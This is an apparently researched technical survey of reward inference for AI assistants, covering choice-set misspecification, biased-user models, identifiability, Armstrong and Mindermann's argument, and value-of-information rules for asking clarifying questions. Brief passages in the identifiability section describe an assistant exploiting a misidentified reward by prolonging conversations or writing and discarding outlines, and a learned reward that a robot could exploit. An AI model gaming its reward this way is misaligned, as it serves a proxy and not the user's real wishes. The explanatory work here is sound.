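When the user doesn't state which options they considered, the assistant has to guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

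The same error can reverse what an assistant learns about a user's preferred summary length. Suppose a user wants five lines, but a fault leaves her with only drafts of 20 and 40 lines, and she picks the 20-line draft. The assistant believes that she saw drafts of 5, 10 and 20 lines, so it thinks she picked the longest. With the reward −|L − θ|, β = 0.1 and equal initial probabilities for θ = 5 and θ = 40, it calculates odds of about 5 to 1 that she wants 40 lines. With the correct options, the odds would be about 7 to 1 that she wants five.

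Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to infer how much a person disliked lava and long routes. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's true options. The worst errors had the same structure as the summary example. The best option was in the robot's set but not available to the person, and the person had other options that the set left out. Average regret in these cases was 2.06, and the highest was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all of the person's real options as well as some the person didn't have, average regret was 0.23. In that case, the robot's belief can't move directly away from the truth, because the set always includes something worse than what the person chose.

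When in doubt, it is therefore better to assume too many options than too few. If the assistant in the summary example adds the 40-line draft to its imagined set, its odds become almost even. That is still a poor result, but the assistant is no longer confidently wrong. Freedman and colleagues also point out that a choice outside the assumed set proves the set wrong, and that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour.

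They generated most of these sets at random. In one further test, the simulated person had the plausible habit of considering only routes that end at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the better route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

### One hundred drafts

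A wrong estimate of effort can do as much damage as a wrong set of options. Suppose a user wants short summaries, but the assistant always shows her long ones. She accepts 60% of them because editing is tiresome. The assistant assumes that people accept 80% of the drafts they want and 20% of those they don't.

In 100 typical rounds she accepts 60 drafts and edits 40. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that she wants long summaries by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each edit divides them by 4. If the odds were even at the start, they are now

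(0.8/0.2)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.8)⁴⁰ = 4²⁰

to 1 for "long", or about a trillion to one. The true acceptance rates are 80% for wanted drafts and 60% for unwanted ones. With those figures, an acceptance is weak evidence for "long" and an edit is fairly strong evidence for "short", so the same 100 rounds give odds of

(0.6/0.8)⁶⁰ × (0.4/0.2)⁴⁰ ≈ 35,000

to 1 for "short". More data makes the first assistant worse, since every five typical rounds multiply its odds for the wrong answer by 4.

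The Boltzmann formula can produce both sets of figures. Let v be the value to the user of getting the length she wants, and k the effort of an edit. When the assistant shows a long draft, the probability of acceptance is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(k + v))) if she wants long summaries, and

1 / (1 + exp(−β(k − v))) if she wants short ones.

The assumed rates of 80% and 20% follow if k = 0, so the assistant has in effect assumed that editing takes no effort. The true rates of 80% and 60% follow if avoiding the effort of an edit matters to her about 1.8 times as much as getting the right length. Changing β doesn't solve the problem. If k = 0, a user who wants short summaries never accepts more than half of the long ones, whatever β is, so an acceptance rate of 60% favours "long". Lowering β only makes the assistant less confident in its wrong conclusion that she wants long summaries.

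However, the assistant doesn't need the exact figure. If it assumed that people accept 50% of unwanted drafts, it would reach odds of about 4,700 to 1 for "short". Any assumption between about 37% and 80% leads to the right conclusion here.

### Biases that help inference

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the same question for a range of human biases. They simulated each bias by changing a part of the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. For example, a short-sighted user gives later rewards too little weight, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The simulations included 20 random decision problems with 64 possible reward parameters each. The researchers scored the assistant by *log loss*, which is lower when the assistant gives more probability to the true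 θ.

An assistant that knows a user's bias can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational user, whom the researchers had expected to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps of behaviour, this was true at some setting of every type of bias they modelled except loss aversion. A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much she valued speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whichever reward function she had. The assistant's log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for an assistant that learned nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The log loss was then 0.690, about the same as narrowing four candidates down to two.

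These biases made the assistant's inferences much less accurate when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. Its conclusions could be worse than the belief it held before observing the user. In one grid world, a short-sighted user walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

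Chan and colleagues also tested an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. Similarly, a rough allowance for the effort of editing was enough with the 100 drafts. These experiments used only simulated users, and real people have many biases at once.

### How much error a model can tolerate

No user model will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions. For any user model and any set of observations from such a task, there is a possible user who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and for every θ, but whose inferred θ is badly wrong.

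In their illustration, the user picks a number between 0 and 1. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is vastly more likely to pick a number in one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the single observed number lies inside it, this is overwhelming evidence that θ is tiny, and an assistant that doesn't know about this quirk will miss it. The proof needs the quirk to coincide exactly with the data, which seems very unlikely in a real user.

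Hong and colleagues then rule out such quirks with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. It implies, roughly, that once an increase in θ has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/m) × D

where D is the average difference between the user's real behaviour and the model (measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and m measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the user model therefore halves the limit on the error in θ. The condition is plausible for many tasks, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

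Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they simulated users who were short-sighted, misjudged how things move, or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from near-perfect play to this imitation, the estimated position of the landing pad became more accurate. These results don't protect the assistant with the 100 drafts, because its assumed acceptance rate of 20% for unwanted drafts is far from the true 60%.

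Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They assume the learner has unlimited data and ask which errors in the user model still let it learn a reward function that has exactly the same best policies as the true one, or that ranks all policies correctly.

| Assumed user model | Best policies are right if | Ranking of all policies is right if |
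|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | the model is exactly right and she uses every optimal action | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | she takes the best actions most often in every state | she is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy (she balances reward against randomness) | no simple condition | she fits the model, with any weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of these to errors in its assumptions. An assistant that uses it can find the best policy with the wrong β, and even when the user's mistakes follow some other pattern, as long as the best action is still the one she takes most often. The user with the 100 drafts doesn't meet this condition if the assistant leaves effort out of the reward, because editing is then the best action and she does it only 40% of the time.

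None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes. Both errors are easy to make with a real user. Suppose a minute spent explaining that she wants five lines would save her a month of trimming. If she thinks only about this morning, or doesn't realise that the assistant can learn, she won't explain. An assistant that assumes she is far-sighted and well informed will take her silence as a sign that the length suits her.

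Skalse and Abate accept that a small error of this kind will probably lead to a similar but not identical policy. Hong and colleagues derive limits for both errors, but these are very loose for users who look far ahead. If the true discount factor is 0.98 and the assistant assumes 0.99, the limit on the difference in behaviour is 100 times the number of actions times the largest reward. For small errors of this kind, the experiments are therefore more reassuring than the theorem.

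### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each of a person's mistakes as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can take three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day. If the assistant already knows that she wants to get to work quickly, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence, because her past choices don't affect its predictions.

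An alternative model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. The probability that the user follows policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the expected total reward from π. Better policies are more likely, but a user with a slightly bad policy sticks to it. The assistant updates its belief about her policy after each action, so if she takes route A on four days, it predicts that she will probably take it on the fifth.

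Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game where two players make and deliver soup. On all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained on many recordings of human play, even though it adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. It also led to better teamwork than the Boltzmann model when the partner was a program that imitated human players. The reward was known throughout, so these tests didn't measure how well either model learns preferences. They are still relevant to preference learning, because a model that can't predict people's actions when their goal is known is a poor basis for inferring their goal from those actions.

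Repeated mistakes also make an assistant overconfident. If a user accepts 20 drafts in a row because she always forwards them from her phone, an assistant using the 80%/20% model treats the acceptances as 20 separate pieces of evidence and reaches the same odds of 4²⁰ to 1. The 20 acceptances reflect one habit, so they should count for little more than one acceptance.

### Fitting the model to data

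A developer can replace the assumptions with measurements, but needs examples of behaviour from people whose wishes are already known. This is because the same actions generally fit many combinations of reward and user model, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. For the summaries, the developer could ask a sample of users what length they want and then record how often they accept drafts of each length. With a hundred unwanted drafts, the measured acceptance rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true 60%, which is close enough. However, Chan and colleagues warn that this method can be circular, because if the users' stated wishes are themselves biased, the fitted model will have the same bias without anyone noticing.

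*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) uses no explicit user model. It trains a neural network on pairs of behaviour and known reward to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards where an object should go without picking it up. The network inferred a reward from these gestures, and a robot trained on that reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

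That test used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their reward. In a related test with misleading demonstrations, the score on the same pick-and-place task fell from 78% to 2% when the researchers cut the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each. On a simpler reaching task, the same cut reduced the score only from 93% to 50%. The network also sometimes learned rewards that a robot could exploit, because the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might explore. Simulators supply these labels with little effort, but for a writing assistant people would have to provide them.

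Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that new users behave like those in the training data. A user would violate this condition if she started teaching once she noticed that the assistant was learning, or if she got tired of teaching. Users may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a person as Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimate of her own reward, and assumes that this estimate approaches the truth over time. Her early choices are then weaker evidence of her settled preferences than her later ones, a difference that a single fitted acceptance rate would not capture.

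### Estimating β

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula and adjust β. Researchers have estimated separate values for different kinds of feedback and for people with different levels of expertise. With the 100 drafts, adjusting β can help only if its value varies from one action to the next, because the assistant can then discount her acceptances and still take her edits seriously.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each human judgement. A language model reads the question, the possible answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability d that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

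β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t − d)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and s controls how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the learned reward. The estimate depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps her full weight.

The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They constructed the human judgements themselves, normally with three biased choices for every sound one. Models trained with the adjusted β preferred biased answers less often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The bias detector was unreliable for some biases, so the team used 20 labelled examples of each type to find out where its output needed reversing.

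Suppose a similar detector halved β for every acceptance in the draft example and left β unchanged for edits. Each acceptance would then multiply the odds for "long" by 2 instead of 4, and the 100 rounds would favour "short" by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. The assistant would still correctly infer the preference of a user who wanted long summaries and accepted 80 of them. But it would get her preference wrong if the detector cut β for acceptances to less than a quarter of its normal value, and it would still get the first user's preference wrong if the detector cut β by less than a third. Someone has to set the size of the cut, which again requires some cases in which the right answer is known.

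### Keeping several models

The assistant can also treat the user model as another unknown and keep a belief over combinations of θ and user model. Suppose it starts with a probability of one half that the user wants long summaries. It splits the other half equally between two models of a user who wants short summaries, one in which the user accepts 20% of long ones and one in which the user accepts 60%. After the same 100 rounds, its odds are about 17,500 to 1 for "short", which is still half of what the good model alone would give.

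Using a list of candidate user models needs no labelled data, but the list has to include a model that is roughly right, and planning takes longer with every model added. Laidlaw and Dragan's method extends the list to every possible policy, and they needed neural networks to approximate it. The AssistanceZero paper also compares several user models.

A longer list can't help if two models on it predict the same behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this can happen with a biased and an unbiased user. For example, a user might keep choosing between styles of summary and learn from how well each one works. She recognises 90% of the successes but also mistakes 30% of the failures for successes. A style that works half the time then seems to her to work 60% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. She makes each choice with the same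 probability as an unbiased user whose style really does work 60% of the time, so an assistant that sees only her choices can never learn which of the two she is.

Biechy and colleagues show that an assistant can sometimes detect a user's bias by intervening. A user with confirmation bias dismisses more failures the more she trusts a style. To test for this, the assistant can make a style she trusts fail many times in a row and see whether she keeps using it, as a strongly biased user would, or gives it up. They calculate how many failures are enough for a given level of certainty. The user has to put up with all of those failures, and the test may still not detect her bias if it is fixed regardless of what she believes.

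## Finding out what the user's behaviour cannot reveal

If an assistant is unsure what a user wants because it has seen too little of her behaviour, more observation helps. But when several values of the reward parameter θ predict exactly the same behaviour, the assistant cannot distinguish between them by collecting more observations of the same kind. The parameter is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its true value.

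A single repeated choice is enough to show the problem. Suppose a user picks draft A over draft B 80% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula,

β × (R(A) − R(B)) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

After ten choices, the assistant's estimate of that 80% is typically off by about 13 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is off by 0.4. But however many choices the assistant sees, they determine only the product of β, which measures the user's consistency, and the difference in value between A and B. The same 80% could come from an erratic user (β = 1) who values A 1.39 points more than B, or from a more consistent user (β = 4) who values it only 0.35 points more.

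The assistant can ignore this if it only has to choose between A and B, because A is better either way. But it matters if the assistant can produce A only by interrupting her with a question, and its designer deducts 1 point for an interruption. Interrupting her is then worthwhile if β = 1 but not if β = 4.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions various kinds of data cannot rule out, even in unlimited amounts. If two reward functions would produce the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless as long as both would lead the assistant to act the same way.

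Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is usually harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters only when the assistant weighs the user's reward against something measured separately, such as the burden of an interruption.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if the interaction lasts equally long whatever the assistant does. If it can end early, an extra point for each round of revision gives the assistant a reason to prolong the conversation. A constant also matters if the assistant could leave the task undone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a Boltzmann-rational user's behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions open to her. If the gaps between drafts stayed the same, she would choose between them in the same way whether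 the best was worth 10 points or −10, so we can't tell from her choices whether she wants a summary at all. Researchers often select one candidate reward function by adding a normalisation, such as setting the reward for one action to zero, but this adds no evidence that the candidate is right.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), which is zero once the task is over, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

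R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole task, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which no policy can change. Suppose a user has to write an outline before she can write a summary. She might value only the summary, at 10 points, or she might value the outline at 4 and turning it into a summary at 6. The total is 10 in both cases (ignoring discounting), so she behaves the same way.

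The complete formula also deducts 4 points for abandoning an outline, which keeps the change harmless in new situations. But if the user has never been able to abandon one, her behaviour contains no evidence of the deduction, and the assistant may learn a reward without it. If the assistant then gets a tool that can discard outlines, it could earn more by writing and discarding them than by finishing summaries. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that richer data on the same task doesn't help. An extra assumption can help. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses sparsity, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Here, sparsity would favour the version in which only the summary counts, which would be wrong for a user who likes outlines for their own sake.

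The user's behaviour may also not reveal how reward is divided between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose her behaviour shows that emailing a summary to a colleague is worth 5 points more to her than not sending it, and the colleague reads half of these emails. A read email could be worth 10 points and an unread one nothing, or both could be worth 5. If a new colleague reads 90% of his emails, sending him one is worth 9 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

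Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds change like this, the old behaviour is consistent with any value. The new email could be worth −20 points, if a read email is worth −26.25 and an unread one 36.25. Those numbers look absurd only because we already have some idea of what people want from their emails. The designer can avoid the problem by assuming that reward depends on the action and not its outcome, but the assistant would then value the email at 5 points however few people read it.

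Some kinds of feedback leave less open than others. The table assumes unlimited data and, where the user makes Boltzmann-type mistakes, a known β.

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Her best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including scale and shaping |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour in every situation | Shaping, and moving reward between the outcomes of an action |
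| Comparisons of complete episodes, with Boltzmann mistakes | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and the reward for anything out of reach |
| Comparisons of episodes or any parts of them, with Boltzmann mistakes | Only the reward for steps that can't happen |
| The same comparisons without mistakes | Always the scale, and in some tasks nearly everything except the order |

A user's comparisons are more informative when she sometimes makes mistakes, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how close two options are in value to her. If she never errs, she always picks five lines over eight and eight over forty, which reveals only the order of her preferences. The order isn't enough to decide between delivering eight lines for certain and using a method that produces five or forty with equal probability. She would want the eight lines if five, eight and forty lines are worth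 0, −3 and −35 to her, but she would prefer the gamble if they are worth 0, −1 and −1.2. The advantage of mistakes depends on their following the Boltzmann formula exactly, which real mistakes are unlikely to do.

As long as the task stays the same, every kind of feedback in the table except the last is enough to find a best policy. The same feedback may not be enough when the assistant has to act in a new situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in states the user never visits. For example, a year of trimmed reports may reveal nothing about how long she wants the summary of a contract to be.

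### Any goal can explain any behaviour

These results assume that the assistant knows how the user turns her wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which covers everything between her wishes and her actions, including skill, bias and false beliefs. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, p(R) = π. They also suppose that the assistant already knows π, so it can predict what she would do in every situation and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

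Every reward function is then compatible with what the assistant knows, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The assistant therefore has no safe policy, since every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

When several explanations fit the evidence, the usual approach is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three degenerate pairs, described below for a user who trims long summaries.

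- She wants nothing. Her planner simply lists what she does, and her reward is always zero.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 point, every other action earns 0, and she picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes costs 1 point, every other action costs nothing, and she picks the worst.

A program for any of these degenerate pairs needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. Every correct explanation of her behaviour also generates π, so none can be much shorter. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language.

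Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't show whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. Suppose she wants five lines and acts fairly sensibly. A user who wanted to be as far from five lines as possible, and who acted against her own interests just as reliably, would behave the same way. Describing this second user takes only a few more symbols, to reverse the signs of the planner and the reward.

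The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The true pair has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that π alone can't supply them.

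### Objections to the argument

The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published the reviews (NeurIPS, 2018). One reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about regret in 2017, and wanted better support for the assumption that the true pair is complex even for someone who knows π. The authors' reply persuaded this reviewer on complexity but not on novelty. Another reviewer objected that the paper contained no human data and that existing methods perform well enough in practice.

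The conjecture has a more serious difficulty. Each degenerate pair contains a program for π. If the shortest such program runs the user's true planner on her true reward, then the true pair is the simplest explanation and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer. A pair can be enormously complex and still be simpler than every alternative. The failure to find the true pair so far proves little, since physics is also unfinished and simplicity has been a good guide there.

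The comparison with physics has limits, though. Two theories that predict the same observations are equally useful for predicting them, but an assistant must also promote R and compensate for the faults in p, so it will do the wrong thing if it separates the two incorrectly. The shortest description of a human brain may not divide into a planner and a reward. The conjecture remains unproved, but the case of reversed signs doesn't depend on it. In that case, the right answer is at most a few symbols shorter than the reversed one, and observing her behaviour can't increase that difference.

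Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute wouldn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as π itself. One could instead require the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a mixture of degenerate pairs, each covering some of the situations, would meet that requirement.

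Even if the user says she wants five lines, her words don't rule out reversed preferences. π includes everything she would say, so the user with reversed preferences says the same words. The assistant has to assume that she means them. Anyone would assume this of an ordinary user, but her behaviour alone can't confirm it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. These concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree in their judgements of one another, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The assumptions can be modest: Schwarzer and colleagues mention a 2017 study that estimated people's driving expertise by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

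Two assumptions rule out all the strange explanations of the summary user's behaviour. If her reward depends only on the summary and her effort, she can't simply value whatever actions she takes. If she gets what she wants more often than chance would allow, she can't be indifferent to everything or consistently self-defeating. The Boltzmann model with a reward based on length and effort includes both assumptions and leaves the assistant to learn which length she prefers. The model can still mislead the assistant if the designer gets the details wrong. For example, the model used by the assistant with the 100 drafts left out effort.

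### Changing the situation

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites. Most observers would wait to see what she did in a hand where she knew Bob's cards. Her choice would show which goal she has only if we assume she is competent, but with that assumption, changing the situation can reveal a great deal about what a person wants.

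The same approach works for the 100 long drafts, of which the user accepted 60. With v again as the value of the right length and k as the effort of an edit, β(k − v) ≈ 0.41 if she wants short summaries and β(k + v) ≈ 0.41 if she wants long ones. Both equations have solutions with positive k and v, so an assistant that doesn't know k couldn't tell which length she wants, however many long drafts it showed her.

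Now suppose the assistant also shows her short drafts, and she accepts 80% of those. If lengthening a draft takes as much effort as cutting one, the difference in acceptance rates must come from the length, so she wants short summaries. The two rates also determine the ratio of k to v, but not the overall scale. They also don't rule out the possibility that lengthening a draft is much harder than cutting one, in which case she may accept the short drafts only to avoid the work.

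Changing the odds would also resolve the email case. If sending an email is worth 5 points when the colleague reads half of them and 9 points when he reads 90%, a read email must be worth 10 points and an unread one 0. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related general result, proved in 2022. If the environments differ enough (formally, if their transition matrices are linearly independent), the learned reward transfers to new environments even when it isn't fully identified.

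In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant chooses the environments itself. It announces its policy before each episode, and the user plans her actions around it. In the paper's test, the two players steered a cart through a 7 × 7 grid containing rewards of 1, 2 and 3 points, and only the user knew where these were. At each step the assistant unlocked two of the four doors around the cart and the user chose a direction, so each policy created a different maze.

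After a few mazes, the assistant's regret was much lower than that of a learner that watched the user in only one maze. In another test, the user made Boltzmann mistakes with a β the assistant didn't know. Seeing more routes through the same maze improved the assistant's estimate of the reward, but seeing routes through new mazes improved it far more. The users were simulated, and the results are averages of only five or ten runs.

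Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that if the user always responds optimally and the assistant can create any environment, her response in a single environment can be enough to determine her reward up to scale and an added constant. In this environment she has two actions, which are equally good in all but one state. Under any other reward, the action she took would be worse in some state. But the assistant needs the true reward to design the environment, so in practice the method can only check a guess. It also relies on exact ties, and a real user who finds two options equally good may choose either.

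In the maze, the user knows exactly what the assistant will do. Real users often don't, and their behaviour then reflects their beliefs as well as their wishes. A user who never asks for tables may dislike them, or may think the assistant can't make them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour can reveal about a person's or system's model of the world. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs, so they chose differently between short stretches of behaviour. The learner assumed that each person judged a stretch partly by what they believed would follow, and it recovered the same reward from both. It still had to assume a Boltzmann-type model of how they chose.

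### Asking and combining

A question can offer a comparison that never comes up in daily work. "Would you rather have this summary or none?" shows whether the summary is worth anything to her, which her choices between drafts can't show. A choice between eight lines for certain and a coin flip between five and forty shows how much worse forty is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited answers about gambles over complete episodes determine everything about the reward except its scale, shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and the reward for anything unreachable.

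These guarantees depend on how accurate the user's answers are. A user may not know how she would feel about a forty-line summary until she gets one, and people sometimes invent a preference when asked. Each question also takes up her time, so the assistant has to decide which ones are worth asking.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each rules out something that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues warn that within a single environment most kinds leave similar things open. A new kind of feedback can also bring its own unknown β. But a suitable combination can resolve the 80% case. Suppose the user can turn draft B into A with one minute of editing, and does so half the time when she receives B. Under the Boltzmann formula, an even split means that editing B and leaving it as it is are equally good, whatever β is. The improvement from B to A is therefore worth one minute of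 her time, and the β for her choices between drafts is 1.39 per minute.

If an interruption takes half a minute of her time, the assistant now knows that asking the question to produce A is worthwhile. It still doesn't know how much she values a minute compared with anything she hasn't traded against time. The even split may also have another cause. If she reads half of her drafts on a phone and never edits there, she may value the improvement at far more than a minute.

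## Deciding whether to act or ask while the goal is uncertain

Interrupting a user is worthwhile only if her answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next. Decision theory measures this by the *value of information*, the difference between the assistant's expected reward with the answer and without it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

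### What a question is worth

Suppose the user sends a contract and asks for "the usual summary". She means either five lines, as for her reports (probability 0.6), or a full page (0.4). The right summary is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant acts at once, it should write five lines, for an expected value of 0.6. If it asks first, it always gets the length right, which raises the expected value by 0.4, to 1. If answering takes time and attention worth 0.1 to her, the net value is 0.9, which is 0.3 more than acting at once.

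Now suppose she can correct a wrong summary, and that doing so lowers the reward by 0.15 with no other loss. Acting first then earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.85 with probability 0.4, or 0.94 on average. This is better than asking, because a question lowers the reward every time, while a correction is needed only 40% of the time. Asking becomes better again once a correction lowers the reward by more than 0.25. If the assistant sends the summary straight to a client, a correction may lower the reward by far more than that.

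Whether to act or ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. After two trimmed reports, the assistant in the earlier example was 97% sure that the user wanted five lines. Suppose there is no chance of correction. For a summary worth 1, acting has an expected value of 0.97 and asking has an expected value of 0.9, so acting is better. For a summary worth 10, the values are 9.7 and 9.9, so asking is better. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold will get one of these cases wrong.

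Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule for an assistant built on a language model:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

value of question q = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here U(θ, a) is the value of action a if θ is true, and V(b) is the value of the best action under belief b. The second sum runs over the possible answers y, where p(y) is the probability of answer y and b_y is the belief after hearing it. The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

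An answer has value only if it could change the action. If the user answers carelessly and is right 80% of the time, the assistant should still follow her answer, and the question is worth 0.2 before subtracting the penalty for asking. If she is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because guessing "five lines" is also right 60% of the time. Reducing uncertainty is therefore a poor goal in itself. The user may be equally likely to read the summary on paper or on a screen, but asking which is useless if the same summary suits both.

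Asking a question that carries no penalty can't make things worse on average, provided that the assistant updates its belief correctly and can still choose any action it could have chosen before. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof, which assumes that the user's answers are as probable as the assistant thinks. An assistant with a bad user model can misread an answer, so asking may do harm even when it carries no penalty.

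The assistant can also get information from sources other than the user. If she asks for a summary of "the latest contract", the assistant may be able to identify it by checking the dates in a folder. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) treats such checks as a third option besides acting and asking, and trains an assistant to separate doubts about the user's goal, which only she can resolve, from doubts about facts. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that the choice should depend on how likely a further observation is to resolve the doubt and how easily the assistant can undo its action.

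Dong and colleagues tested their rule using probabilities estimated by a language model. The model estimates how likely each θ is, predicts the answers to each question, and then re-estimates the probabilities given each possible answer. In one test, the model had to identify an animal (worth 1 point) or a patient's disease (worth 10) by asking yes-or-no questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a deduction of 0.05 points per question, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of several rival methods after tuning. With a deduction of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than never asking, so the loss suggests that the model's estimates were inaccurate. They were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

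The burden a question places on the user is also hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, whereas *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies of office work in which the harm from an interruption depended on its timing.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The contract example has only two possible goals, so the assistant can do the calculation exactly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

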